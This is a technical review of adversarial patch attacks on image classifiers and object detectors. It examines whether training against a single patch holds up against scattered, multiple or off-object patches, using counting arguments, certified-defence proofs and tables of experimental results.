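# Multiple, Scattered and Off-Object Adversarial Patches against Models Trained on a Single Patch

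## How models are trained against one patch, and which attacks that leaves out

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely to make a vision model give a wrong output. The attacker can paste the patch into a digital image, or print it and stick it on a wall, a shirt or a road sign. One defence is to train the model to answer correctly on patched images. In this training, each image, or each object in it, usually carries a single unbroken patch. Real attackers are not limited to this, so the question is how much of the protection remains when they use several patches, cut one patch into pieces, or put the patch in the background.

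### Classifiers, detectors and the first printed patch

An image classifier outputs a probability for every class on a fixed list and labels the whole picture with the most probable one. An object detector outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) divides detectors into single-stage ones, which predict boxes and classes in one pass through a network, and two-stage ones, which first propose regions that may hold an object and then classify each region. It also distinguishes two goals of attacks on detectors, which are hiding a real object and making the detector report one that is not there.

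In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) introduced a printed patch that works in any scene. A standard classifier labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. To make the patch work in new scenes, they maximised the average log-probability of "toaster" over many training images, with the patch at random positions, sizes and angles.

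Their explanation was that a classifier has to pick out the most salient item in the frame, and a patch can be more salient than any real object. They therefore expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch lay and get the rest of the image right. *DPatch* (2018) supported this for the original patch, which had no effect on the two-stage detector Faster R-CNN. But a patch optimised jointly against box positions and classes did fool detectors. In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019), Lee and Kolter built a patch that suppressed the detection of objects far from it in the image.

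### The patch formula and the training objective

Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, write the patched image as

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ

Here x is the original image, an array with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and colour channel. The array δ has the same size and holds the attacker's pixel values. The mask m is 1 at every pixel in the patch and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The attacker's pixels therefore replace the original ones inside the patch, and the rest of the image stays the same. Rao and colleagues use an 8×8 patch on the 32×32 photographs of CIFAR10, a standard test set with ten classes. The patch covers 64 of 1,024 pixels, or 6.25% of the image, and its three colour channels give the attacker 192 numbers to choose.

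*DorPatch* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2024) defines the patch budget as the number of pixels in the patch. Dividing the budget by the area of the image, or of the object's bounding box, gives a fraction that is comparable across image sizes.

Nothing in the formula obliges the ones in m to sit next to each other. That requirement comes from a separate rule about which masks the attacker may use, and the rule enters through the training objective:

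min over w of { E[ max over m, δ of L( f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ δ; w), y ) ] + E[ L( f(x; w), y ) ] }

The classifier is f, with weights w, and y is the true label. The loss L grows as the probability of the true label falls, and E is an average over training images. The inner maximisation represents the attacker, who looks for the patch content and position that increase the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that attack. The second term covers clean images, so that the model stays accurate on them.

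In Rao and colleagues' version, each training step starts with a batch of 100 images, half of which stay clean. On each of the others, the program places a square of random pixels, runs the classifier and computes the loss. It then shifts every value in the square by a small fixed amount, up or down, whichever should increase the loss, and clips the result to the legal range of colours. It does this 25 times, in some variants also moving the square slightly when that raises the loss, and keeps the patch that gave the highest loss. The program then updates the weights to lower the loss on patched and clean images together. The next batch needs new patches because the update has slightly changed the model.

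Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, search for a position differently. They slide a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it raises the loss most, then optimise the pixels there. Either way, the program only approximates the inner maximum.

Adversarial training with patches was applied to detectors later than to classifiers. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, could cite only a few earlier works on it, all on classifiers. Their method keeps the min–max scheme, replaces the classifier's loss with the detector's, and allows at most one patch area per object, inside its bounding box. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, prepare their patches in advance and paste one inside each person's bounding box with probability 0.25.

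### Three attacks that the training leaves out

Wu and colleagues state the rule for masks most explicitly. Their attacker has one rectangle of fixed dimensions, which they write imposes a "contiguity constraint" that they justify by common physical limits on attackers. Such a rule sets the number of pieces (one per image, or one per object), whether the pixels form a solid block, and where the block may lie.

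Patch placement varies considerably between methods. Wu and colleagues allow their rectangle anywhere in the image. Rao and colleagues keep their square off the central 10×10 pixels, where they assume the object's essential features are. The two detector methods keep the patch inside a bounding box. The permitted positions and their frequencies form the placement distribution, which determines whether a background patch is new to a model. Such a patch may be ordinary for a classifier trained with a rectangle that can go anywhere, but it is mostly new to a detector trained with patches inside boxes. Crowds are an exception, because a patch on one person is off-object for the person standing next to them.

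This report covers three departures from the rule. In the first, the attacker uses several patches, each perhaps as large as the one in training. In the second, the attacker splits one budget among separate pieces. A well-known physical example is the stop-sign attack that Wu and colleagues simulate, which puts a set of stickers on the sign. As He and colleagues point out, a patch does not have to be spatially bounded to be physically realisable. In the third, the patch does not overlap the object whose recognition it is meant to disturb. The banana experiment used such a patch, as did LaVAN, an early attack on classifiers. According to *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025), LaVAN places a small visible blob on the background.

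It is hard to predict how a patch-trained model will handle other arrangements of patches. The model might learn to discount any local evidence that conflicts with the rest of the image, in which case the number and position of the patches should matter little. Or it might learn to discount only one solid block of roughly the training size, in roughly the training positions. Both would lower the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine which one the model learns. Li and colleagues note that adversarial training often does poorly against threats it did not include, which is a reason for caution, but their point is not specific to scattered patches.

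### Holding the area constant

An attacker can use more patches either by splitting the original patch or by adding new ones. Cutting the 8×8 patch on a 32×32 image into four 4×4 pieces keeps the attacker at 64 pixels, while adding three more 8×8 patches brings the total to 256, a quarter of the image. Only the first attack isolates the effect of scatter. The second also quadruples the number of pixels the attacker controls, so if it beats a patch-trained model, either change could be the cause.

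Patch area by itself has a large effect on how well an attack works. Rao and colleagues found that the error of an undefended classifier rose with patch size, levelling off at about 8×8 on CIFAR10. *Area is all you need* (2023) reports that shrinking a patch weakened it, and that total area is the larger factor in how well a patch works. A fair comparison therefore tests one patch of area A against k patches of area A/k each.

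Many multi-patch attacks are not designed to test the effect of dividing a fixed area into several patches. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attack models that give text answers to questions about images. They divide the image into equal tiles, rank the tiles by how much blanking each one changes the answer, and replace them with optimised noise one after another until the attack succeeds or reaches a preset maximum. Each added tile increases both the number of patches and their total area, so a success with many tiles could be due to the larger area rather than the number of patches.

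A patch's shape can matter even when its area barely changes. Wu and colleagues trained models with a long rectangle and with a square of nearly the same area. On faces, the choice made almost no difference once the training attack ran for enough iterations. On traffic signs, where the patches were 10×5 and 7×7 pixels, the model trained with the square was clearly more robust to the sticker attack. Both shapes were solid blocks used in training, so the result bears only indirectly on scattered patches.

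The sizes of on-object and off-object patches can be reported in different units. Li and colleagues describe one of their test patches as 1% to 5% of the area of the object's box, which is 200 to 1,000 pixels for a 100×200-pixel box. Lee and Kolter's patch measures between 80×80 and 120×120 pixels in a 416×416 image, or 6,400 to 14,400 pixels in area. A background patch can easily be larger than the object it hides, so comparing it with a patch on the object makes sense only if both have the same area in pixels or the same share of the image.

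### Measuring the damage

The usual measure for classifiers is robust error, the share of test images that the model misclassifies either without an attack or under one. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. Rao and colleagues count an image as an error if any of 33 attack attempts with different random starts succeeds.

The measure for detectors is average precision (AP). A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps a true box enough, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. To compute AP, one ranks all predictions by confidence and, at each point in the list, calculates precision (the fraction of predictions so far that are correct) and recall (the fraction of true objects found so far). AP is the area under the precision-recall curve, and mAP is the mean of AP over all classes, as *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction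 and Conformal mAP* (2025) explains. AP50 requires an overlap of at least 50%, while another common version averages AP over ten thresholds from 50% to 95%. *A Comprehensive Review of Modern Object Segmentation Approaches* (2023) notes that people who work with COCO, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, often use AP and mAP interchangeably.

These details change the numbers a lot. Li and colleagues report AP50, while Bayer and colleagues average over the ten thresholds, so their figures can't be compared directly. The minimum confidence for keeping a box also affects the score. Lee and Kolter's unattacked detector scored an mAP of 55.4% with a minimum of 0.001 and 40.9% with a minimum of 0.5.

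A patch on an object also covers part of it, which lowers detection accuracy even if the patch is not adversarial. Bayer and colleagues measured this with plain grey squares, which lowered their ordinary detector's AP from 0.59 to 0.52. They attribute only the further drop to the adversarial pattern. A background patch covers none of its target, so comparing raw AP would overstate the adversarial effect of the patch on the object.

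### What a direct test requires

Patches also differ in how many images they have to work on. A universal patch is a single design for all images, like the toaster sticker. An attacker optimises an image-specific patch for a single picture, which makes it harder to use in the street but a more severe test. One of Rao and colleagues' patch-trained classifiers had a robust error of 9.1% under a universal patch aimed at one target class, barely above its error on clean images. Its robust error was 45.1% under image-specific patches that could cause any wrong answer. A model that resists scattered universal patches may therefore still fail against scattered image-specific ones.

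The length of the attacker's search matters just as much. Another of their classifiers, trained on randomly placed patches, had a robust error of 16.8% against an attack with 50 optimisation steps and 57.2% against the same attack with 1,000. A scattered attack with a long search will therefore look stronger than a single-patch attack with a short one, regardless of how much the scattering contributes.

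The attacker should also know the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it, and restricted only by the threat model, which states what the attacker may do. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed how easily evaluations fall short of this standard by circumventing thirteen published defences, almost all of which had come with some adaptive evaluation. For patch-trained detectors, Bayer and colleagues found that patches re-optimised against hardened models did much more damage on average than patches made for the original model.

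A direct test therefore needs a model trained against single patches and an attack optimised from scratch against that model under the new mask rule. Fooling an ordinary model with scattered patches shows only that an undefended model is vulnerable, which single-patch attacks had already shown. If scattered patches made for an ordinary model fail on a patch-trained one, the reason may be that they don't transfer between models. The cleanest design attacks the same patch-trained model twice with equal optimisation effort, once using a single block and once using separate pieces with the same total area.

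A successful scattered attack shows that the model's protection has a gap, although it does not contradict a claim of robustness to only one patch. A failed attack may only mean that the search was poor, since finding good positions for several patches is harder than finding one for a single patch.

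## What counting arguments and proofs say about a divided patch

Single-patch training lowers the worst loss over every way of filling a single block at every permitted position. An attacker who cuts the block into pieces can use attacks outside that set, and a low worst loss over the attacks used in training puts no limit on the loss these new attacks can cause.

### One square and four squares

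Take a 32×32 image and a budget of 64 pixels. The top left corner of an 8×8 square can lie in any of 25 rows and 25 columns, which gives 625 positions. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, give the same count in general form: a patch of side p has (N − p + 1)² positions in an image of side N. A 4×4 square therefore has 841. Choosing four of these gives

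841 × 840 × 839 × 838 / 24 ≈ 2.07 × 10¹⁰

combinations, including some in which the squares overlap and change fewer than 64 pixels.

Every one-square attack is also a four-square attack, because four 4×4 squares pushed together make an 8×8 square. A model that withstood all four-square attacks would therefore withstand all one-square attacks too. The reverse is not true in general. An artificial counterexample is a classifier that is always right except when all four corner pixels of the image are pure red, tested on images with no red corners. An 8×8 square can reach only one corner, so no single patch causes an error. Four red 4×4 squares, one in each corner, make the classifier fail on every image.

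A guarantee for the 8×8 square extends to some divided patches. Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a square may leave some of its pixels unchanged, so the guarantee also covers any shape that fits inside. A 4×4 square has 25 positions within an 8×8 square, and there are 12,650 ways to choose four of them. The 8×8 square itself has 625 positions, so the guarantee covers at most 7.9 million arrangements of four 4×4 squares, fewer than one in 2,600 of the total.

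The same reasoning applies to placement. If the square may not touch the central 10×10 pixels, as in Rao and colleagues' training, 336 of the 625 positions remain. A low loss at those positions does not guarantee a low loss at the other 289.

These counts don't measure how dangerous the patches are, because many arrangements probably have nearly the same effect, and a network could resist billions of them for the same reason. The counts matter more for training, because a program can try all 625 positions of one square at each step, with some extra computation, but it cannot try 20 billion arrangements.

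### Votes from small windows

A certificate is a proof that no set of patches of a stated number, size and shape can change the model's output for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and for which such a proof exists. It is a lower bound on the model's accuracy under any attack of the stated kind. Most certificates depend on how a defence assembles its prediction, not on adversarial training, so they are indirect evidence about patch-trained models. They are useful here because the reader can see exactly where each proof assumes a single patch.

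*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a defense in which a network classifies an image from one small square window at a time, with the rest blanked out. For each window, the network can vote for one class, several classes or none. The window moves to every possible position, wrapping around at the edges, so a 32×32 image has 1,024 windows. The class with the most votes wins.

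An attacker can change only the votes of windows that touch the patch. If the patch has side p and the window has side w, a window that touches the patch can start at p + w − 1 places horizontally and as many vertically. The patch therefore touches (p + w − 1)² windows. At worst, each of them stops voting for the leading class and starts voting for the runner-up, which shrinks the lead by two. The prediction is certain to survive if

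lead of the winning class ≥ 2(p + w − 1)²

plus one vote if a tie would go to the rival.

With windows of side 4, an 8×8 patch touches 11² = 121 windows, so the required lead is 242. Four 4×4 patches, spaced so that no window touches two of them, touch 4 × 7² = 196 windows, which raises the required lead to 392 even though the attacker still changes 64 pixels. More windows lie partly outside a patch because four small squares have more total border than one large square. Dividing a p×p patch into k equal, well-separated squares raises the number of windows of side w that it touches to (p + √k(w − 1))².

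| How the attacker divides 64 pixels | Windows touched, of 1,024 | Lead required |
|---|---|---|
| One 8×8 square | 121 | 242 |
| Four 4×4 squares | 196 | 392 |
| Sixteen 2×2 squares | 400 | 800 |
| Sixty-four single pixels | 1,024 | 2,048 |

Changing one pixel in each 4×4 tile of the image, 64 pixels in all, is enough to reach every window. No class can lead by more than 1,024 votes, so a certificate against 64 scattered pixels is impossible.

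Levine and Feizi got their best results with vertical bands instead of square windows. Each vote uses one band of width w and the full height of the image, so a patch of width p touches p + w − 1 bands. With bands of width 4, the 8×8 patch touches 11 of the 32 bands and requires a lead of 22 votes. Four 4×4 patches spread across the width touch 28 bands and would require a lead of 56, more than the 32 votes available. The same four patches stacked vertically touch only 7 bands, fewer than the single 8×8 patch. But a certificate has to hold for the worst arrangement, so the band method can't guarantee anything against four 4×4 patches.

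The band method certified 57.58% of CIFAR10 test images against one 5×5 patch. Levine and Feizi also tested their earlier method, which shows the network randomly chosen separate pixels. It certified at most 13.28%, but its guarantee (at 95% confidence) holds for any 25 changed pixels, wherever they lie. Part of the gap reflects the different methods, and 25 isolated pixels are the extreme case of a divided patch. Still, most of the 57.58% depended on the attacker's pixels forming one block.

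*Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) applies the same two counts to ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs, so the problem is not limited to small images. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) argues that the assumptions about patch size and placement do not always hold in practice, for example in medical imaging, where artefacts may be irregular or spread over several regions.

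However, the window count does not apply to ordinary classifiers. *PatchGuard* (2020) reports that each local feature in ResNet-50, a widely used network, depends on a region of 483×483 pixels. This region, the feature's receptive field, is larger than the usual 224×224 input, so even one small patch reaches most features, and dividing it can't add many more. Patch-trained classifiers are mostly ordinary networks, so the higher vote margin is not a reason to expect them to fail.

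### Masks that have to cover the whole patch

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) masks the patch instead of outvoting it, and works with any classifier. By default it uses 36 masks in a 6×6 grid, overlapping enough that at least one covers the whole patch wherever it lies. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, each mask is 64×64 pixels.

The program classifies the image once under each mask. If all 36 labels agree, it outputs that label. If they disagree, it takes each mask that gave a minority label and pairs it with each mask in the set in turn. If a minority label stays the same under all the second masks, the program outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

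The proof requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. If an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides it completely. The masked picture is identical to the clean image under that mask, so its label is correct. That label stays correct under any second mask, so it passes the test. A mask that leaves some of the patch visible may produce a wrong label, but one of the second masks will hide the patch and restore the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test. The first round cannot agree on a wrong label, since at least one of its labels is correct. The output is therefore always correct.

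Each step depends on a picture with no attacker pixels left in it. If the attacker uses two pieces that are farther apart than a mask is wide, no single mask can cover both. In the worst case, all 36 masked pictures then get the same wrong label, so the program never reaches the second round. DorPatch, an attack by He and colleagues, exploits this weakness.

Xiang and colleagues extend the method to K patches by treating every combination of K masks as one mask, so at least one combination hides all the patches. The proof requires checking every combination of 2K masks, and the number of combinations grows quickly with K. With 36 masks and repeats allowed, there are 666 combinations for one patch, 82,251 for two and about 145 million for four.

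The classifier also has to work with more of the image hidden, because smaller pieces allow smaller masks, but not small enough to offset the larger number of masks. By the same sizing rule, the proof for one 32×32 patch uses two masks, which together hide up to 16% of the image. If that patch is divided into four 16×16 pieces, the proof needs eight masks of 50×50 pixels, which together can hide 40%.

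Xiang and colleagues measured the effect of splitting a patch in two while keeping its total area constant, using 500 test images per dataset. Replacing one square covering 2% of the image with two squares of 1% each lowered certified accuracy from 63.2% to 45.8% on ImageNet, from 91.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR10, and from 95.6% to 89.2% on ImageNette, an easier ten-class subset of ImageNet. Letting the attacker choose any rectangle of up to 1% of the image, instead of a 1% square, lowered certified accuracy on ImageNet by a similar amount, from 68.2% to 49.8%. Every uncertainty about the patch's geometry lowers certified accuracy because the method needs masks for every possibility.

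### How many patches recent certificates allow

Byrd Victorica, Dán and Sandberg (2025) observe in *SpaNN* that most defences assume, explicitly or implicitly, one patch per object or even one per image. They name ViP as an exception. It uses masks made of separate regions to protect vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of tiles, against two patches of known size.

*PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) certifies models that assign several labels to one image. The defender can obtain tighter bounds by assuming that the attacker has only one patch, because a single patch cannot be at the worst position for every label at once.

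*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) assumes one solid rectangle of known size at an unknown position. It replaces PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking with one, and arranges the masks so that each possible patch position is fully covered k times. The main experiments use k = 6, and k is unrelated to the number of patches. If the labels predicted for the masked images disagree and one class appears exactly k times, CertMask outputs that class.

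For a 2% patch on ImageNet, Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% with a vision transformer, against 62.1% for PatchCleanser. This improvement applies only to a single patch. Their masks for this patch size are 48 pixels wide, so no mask can cover two pieces farther apart than that. The one-patch figure also calls for some caution, because the paper's four theorems concern the geometry of the masks and do not rule out an attack that makes a wrong class also appear exactly k times.

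*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also assumes one contiguous square patch by default, but it has to account for two because it certifies images that arrive after a system is in use and may already carry a patch. The certificate must hold against one further patch, so the image may differ from the clean original by two patches. To guarantee this for every patched version of a clean image, the classifier must give the clean image the same label under every combination of four masks. *MRCert* notes that this is also the condition for a two-patch guarantee with PatchCURE, a more efficient masking defence in the same line as PatchCleanser.

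On ImageNet, 38.7% of images met the four-mask condition for two 16×16 patches, while PatchCURE's guarantee against one patch of that size held for 63.5%. Two patches have twice the area of one, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of number from that of area. PatchCURE's guarantee against a single 32×32 patch is a better comparison. It held for 53.4% of images, more than the guarantee against two 16×16 patches did, even though those two patches cover half as many pixels.

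Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a voting defence could certify any image against two larger patches of 48×48 pixels, which together cover 4,608 pixels. PatchCleanser certified 46.1% of ImageNet images against one 64×64 patch of 4,096 pixels, although with a different underlying model. MRCert sketches an extension to N patches in its appendix but leaves the formal proof to future work. The extension requires the predicted label to be the same under every combination of 2N masks.

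### Training on squares and testing other shapes

Chiang and colleagues come closer to single-patch training, because they train the network itself against squares and then test it on other shapes. For a given patch position, their method lets the patch pixels take any value from 0 to 1 and calculates, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values each unit in the network could reach. The method certifies an image if the true class is sure to score at least as high as every other class at every patch position. The training loss uses these worst-case scores.

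Even against a single square patch, certified accuracy depends on how many positions the training covers. On MNIST, a set of 28×28 images of handwritten digits, small networks reached a certified accuracy of 60.4% against 5×5 patches when each training step included every position, and 24.1% when each step included one random position. On CIFAR10 the figures were 22.0% and 6.1%. Random sampling would cover a much smaller share of the possible arrangements of several patches than of the positions of one.

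To test other shapes, Chiang and colleagues took their largest square-trained networks and calculated new bounds for each shape. Any transfer is therefore a property of the trained network, since the old proof for squares plays no part. These are the certified accuracies for patches of 25 pixels:

| Shape in the test | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Square, as in training | 59.7% | 30.3% |
| Parallelogram | 55.2% | 30.7% |
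| Diamond | 53.6% | 30.1% |
| Rectangle, worst of several | 50.9% | 25.1% |
| Straight line | 32.4% | 29.0% |

Chiang and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good, which describes the CIFAR10 results better than the MNIST results. Some of the rectangles have slightly more than 25 pixels, which accounts for part of their lower scores. The line has the same number of pixels as the square, but on MNIST it lowered the score by 27 percentage points. It is also the most stretched-out shape tested, so it is perhaps the closest to a scattered patch. But all five shapes are connected, so the experiment does not test a patch in separate pieces.

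Their experiments on sparse attacks do let the attacker change any k pixels, adjacent or not. The method assumes that each unit in the first layer receives the k changes that would affect it most. On MNIST, certified accuracy was 90.8% for four pixels anywhere, almost the same as the 91.5% for one 2×2 patch. For ten pixels, it was 86.8%. On CIFAR10, it was 31.2% for four pixels and 25.6% for ten.

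These networks were trained against sparse attacks from the start, so the results show that such robustness is possible, but not that training on squares produces it. The numbers of pixels are also small, and the best results came from simple fully connected networks. With convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, certified accuracy fell from 90.8% to 75.9% on MNIST and from 25.6% to 13.8% on CIFAR10.

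### Why a divided patch may still be weaker

A patch that prevents certification may still fail to fool the network, because the voting proof assumes that the attacker controls every window the patch touches, even if only one of the window's 16 pixels belongs to the patch. In the 32×32 example, the 8×8 patch completely fills 25 windows, while the four 4×4 patches fill only one each. Windows touched by the single block contain 8.5 attacker pixels on average, compared with 5.2 for the four pieces. The divided patch touches more windows but covers less of each on average, so a network that tolerates slight corruption could handle it better than the single block.

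Small patches are weak on their own. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) reports attacks on MNIST that tried every position and aimed at a chosen wrong class. A 4×4 patch succeeded on 19% of images, a 6×6 patch on 45% and an 8×8 patch on 80%. If four 4×4 pieces could not reinforce one another, they would do no better than the 19% of a single piece. Designing a patch for small sizes may not help. In *Area is all you need*, a patch optimised to work when small was weaker at every size than the standard one.

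A solid block can also cover a whole distinguishing feature, such as an animal's head, while separated pieces leave parts of it visible between them. A small piece also has less room for the shapes and textures that a network associates with another class.

These arguments are limited because an attacker with four movable pieces can always push them together, so the best four-piece attack is at least as strong as the best single block of the same area. A divided patch can be weaker only if something keeps the pieces apart or the attacker's search fails to find the best arrangement.

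Byrd Victorica and colleagues' results on undefended models are mixed. Against image classifiers, they optimised the patches separately for each image, and the attack success rate rose with the number of patches. On ImageNet it was 89.6% with one patch, 94.3% with two and 98.5% with four. On CIFAR10 it was 50.2%, 68.8% and 79.2%. It is unclear whether scattering the patches caused the rise, because their set-up adds a region for each extra patch, which would increase the total area. However, they also write that the attacked region is fixed.

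Against a person detector, Byrd Victorica and colleagues held the total patch area constant, using either one patch covering 20% of the person's box or two covering 10% each. The single patch made the detector lose at least one object in 80.9% of images, and the pair did so in 51.4%. The two small patches were shrunken copies of a design optimised for use alone, and the researchers attribute the drop to the lack of re-optimisation. The result therefore may not show that division itself weakens a patch.

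## Classifier experiments that move a single patch

The simplest change from single-patch training is to move the patch while keeping it whole. In 2020, Rao and colleagues tested this by training classifiers under four placement rules and attacking each classifier under all four. This shows what happens when a patch appears somewhere it never appeared in training.

### Four placement rules

The classifiers were ResNet-20s, which are small convolutional networks, and the images measured 32×32 pixels. Some images came from CIFAR10, where the attacks used the first 1,000 test images. The others came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), with 43 classes of road sign and 1,273 test images. Keeping the 8×8 patch off the central 10×10 pixels leaves a border 11 pixels wide, so the patch can still move all the way around the center.

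The rules differ in how the square gets its position:

- Fixed: the square always sits three pixels from the top and left edges.
- Random: the square gets a random position in each image and stays there.
- Partly optimised: the square starts at a random position. After each update of its pixel values, the program tries shifting it two pixels in one random direction, and keeps the shift if the loss rises.
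- Fully optimised: the program tries all four directions after each update and takes the shift that raises the loss most, if any does.

This search is greedy and looks only two pixels ahead, so it can stop at a mediocre position when a much better one lies farther along the border. Restarting from other positions partly compensates for this.

Rao and colleagues trained one model under each rule, with 25 attack steps per image. For comparison, they trained a normal model and one on images with squares of random noise at random positions. Patch training barely reduced accuracy on clean images. The four patch-trained models had clean errors of 8.7% to 10.1% on CIFAR10, against 9.7% for the normal model, and none did worse than the normal model on GTSRB.

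### Errors at trained and untrained positions

The table gives robust error in per cent. Of the 33 attack attempts on each image, three had 1,000 steps and 30 had 100.

| Training patches | CIFAR10, fixed position | CIFAR10, random positions | CIFAR10, full search | GTSRB, fixed position | GTSRB, random positions | GTSRB, full search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 12.5 | 95.4 | 98.8 |
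| Random noise | 94.5 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 6.7 | 69.2 | 79.9 |
| Fixed | 63.4 | 82.1 | 85.1 | 3.0 | 85.6 | 93.9 |
| Random | 51.0 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 3.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 |
| Partly optimised | 40.4 | 54.2 | 62.8 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 10.4 |
| Fully optimised | 27.9 | 39.6 | 45.1 | 3.3 | 7.4 | 10.6 |

The fixed-position model for traffic signs has an error of 3.0% when patches are at the fixed position used in training and 85.6% when they can appear elsewhere in the border. Part of this gap arises because the fixed position was a poor place for an attack, where even the normal model had an error of only 12.5%. Comparing the two models at the same positions is fairer. Training with patches removed about three quarters of the errors at the fixed position but only about a tenth of those at random positions.

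The attacker also gains from having a choice of positions. An attack at random positions can try up to 33 of them, while the fixed attack makes all its attempts in one place. The randomly trained model gives an idea of how much this matters, since its training already included random positions. Its error on signs rose from 3.4% to 11.3%, a small increase compared with the fixed-position model's.

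On CIFAR10 more of the protection carried over. Fixed-position training lowered the error by 36.5 points at the trained position and by 17.9 points at random ones. But even at the trained position, the fixed-position model had a higher error than the fully optimised model, 63.4% against 27.9%. Perhaps a network trained on a patch that never moves learns to resist only the kind of patch that 25 steps produce, so longer attacks still succeed. Results from a weaker attack, with 50 steps and three attempts, support this reading, as the two models had nearly equal errors at the fixed position, 12.7% and 11.1%.

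Rao and colleagues suggest that location may affect robustness more than patch content does, because on GTSRB, training with plain noise at random positions worked better than training with adversarial patches at a fixed position. On CIFAR10, however, the noise-trained model did worse, failing on 99.7% of images under random-position attacks, compared with 82.1% for the fixed-position model.

### Attack steps and restarts

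The next table shows how robust error on CIFAR10 changes with the attacker's effort when attacks use random positions without location search. The first four columns use three attempts per image, and the last uses 30.

| Training patches | 10 steps | 100 steps | 500 steps | 1,000 steps | 100 steps, 30 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 54.7 | 93.8 | 95.1 | 97.5 | 99.4 |
| Fixed | 31.2 | 43.3 | 63.8 | 73.9 | 71.2 |
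| Random | 16.4 | 18.1 | 37.9 | 57.2 | 33.0 |

In the last row, the attack on the randomly trained model succeeds on more than half the images at 1,000 steps, but an evaluator who stopped at 100 steps could easily overestimate the defence. The model's error rises by less than 2 points between 10 and 100 steps, which makes it look as if the attack has converged and the model resists five patches in six.

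Three attempts of 1,000 steps and 30 attempts of 100 steps both take 3,000 steps in total. The two strategies worked about equally well against the fixed-position model, but the long attempts did far better against the randomly trained model, 57.2% to 33.0%. This would make sense if the fixed-position model has many weak positions, so that trying a new one works as well as refining the patch, while the randomly trained model is fooled mainly by carefully optimised content.

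Attack effort also changes the measured effect of position. With 50 steps and three attempts, the fixed-position model's error rose from 12.7% at its trained position to 48.4% under full location search, a gap of 36 percentage points. With the full set of 33 attempts, the gap shrank to 22 points because the model was also weak at its trained position.

### Is location search worth its cost?

Full location search needs five passes through the network per attack step, one for the current position and four for the shifts. Rao and colleagues therefore also compared models that were each trained with 50 passes per attack, regardless of how those passes were divided.

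On CIFAR10, using the passes to optimise the patch's pixels worked better than using some of them to search for its location. A model trained with 50 steps at random positions had an error of 35.7% under full location search. The fully optimised model in the main table had an error of 45.1%, although its 25 training steps took 125 passes. When full optimisation was limited to 50 passes, it could run only 10 steps, and the error was 56.5%.

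On traffic signs, the partly optimised model had the lowest error at 10.4%, compared with 20.0% for random positions with 50 steps and 23.2% for full optimisation with 10 steps. So it is hard to recommend one method in general, except to advise against training with the patch in only one position. On CIFAR10, a stronger training attack did not make up for the missing positions. Doubling the steps cut the fixed-position model's error under full search only from 85.1% to 76.9%, while the error of the model trained on random positions fell from 63.3% to 35.7%.

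### Limits of the 2020 experiment

Every attack in the study uses one patch. The results show that a patch-trained classifier can fail when a single patch moves, but not what happens when several appear at once, as in the sticker attack that Wu and colleagues simulated against rectangle-trained classifiers. Rao and colleagues mapped where their search ended, using 1,000 restarts of 10 steps each. A patch at nearly any border position could fool the normal model, while patches against the patch-trained models had to reach specific positions. An attacker with two patches could cover two such positions at once, but Rao and colleagues did not test this.

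The experiment also places no patches at the centre, because patches there hide too much of the object and lower accuracy. It therefore could not show whether a model trained this way is protected against a central patch. The border patches are not reliably off-object either, since the placement rule does not depend on where the object ends.

Small differences in the tables mean little, because with 1,000 test images chance alone can move a figure near 60% by about 3 points in either direction, and each training rule produced only one model. The partly optimised model's 62.8% and the randomly trained model's 63.3% are effectively the same. The gaps between fixed-position training and the rest are far too large for this uncertainty to matter.

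### Universal patches at random positions

In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) trained classifiers to resist universal patches. The patches measured 24×24 pixels, about 14% of a 64×64 image, and could cover the centre. Training and testing both shifted the patch at random by up to 26 pixels from the middle, so the experiment does not test a change of placement between the two. It does add evidence on how training and evaluation choices affect the result.

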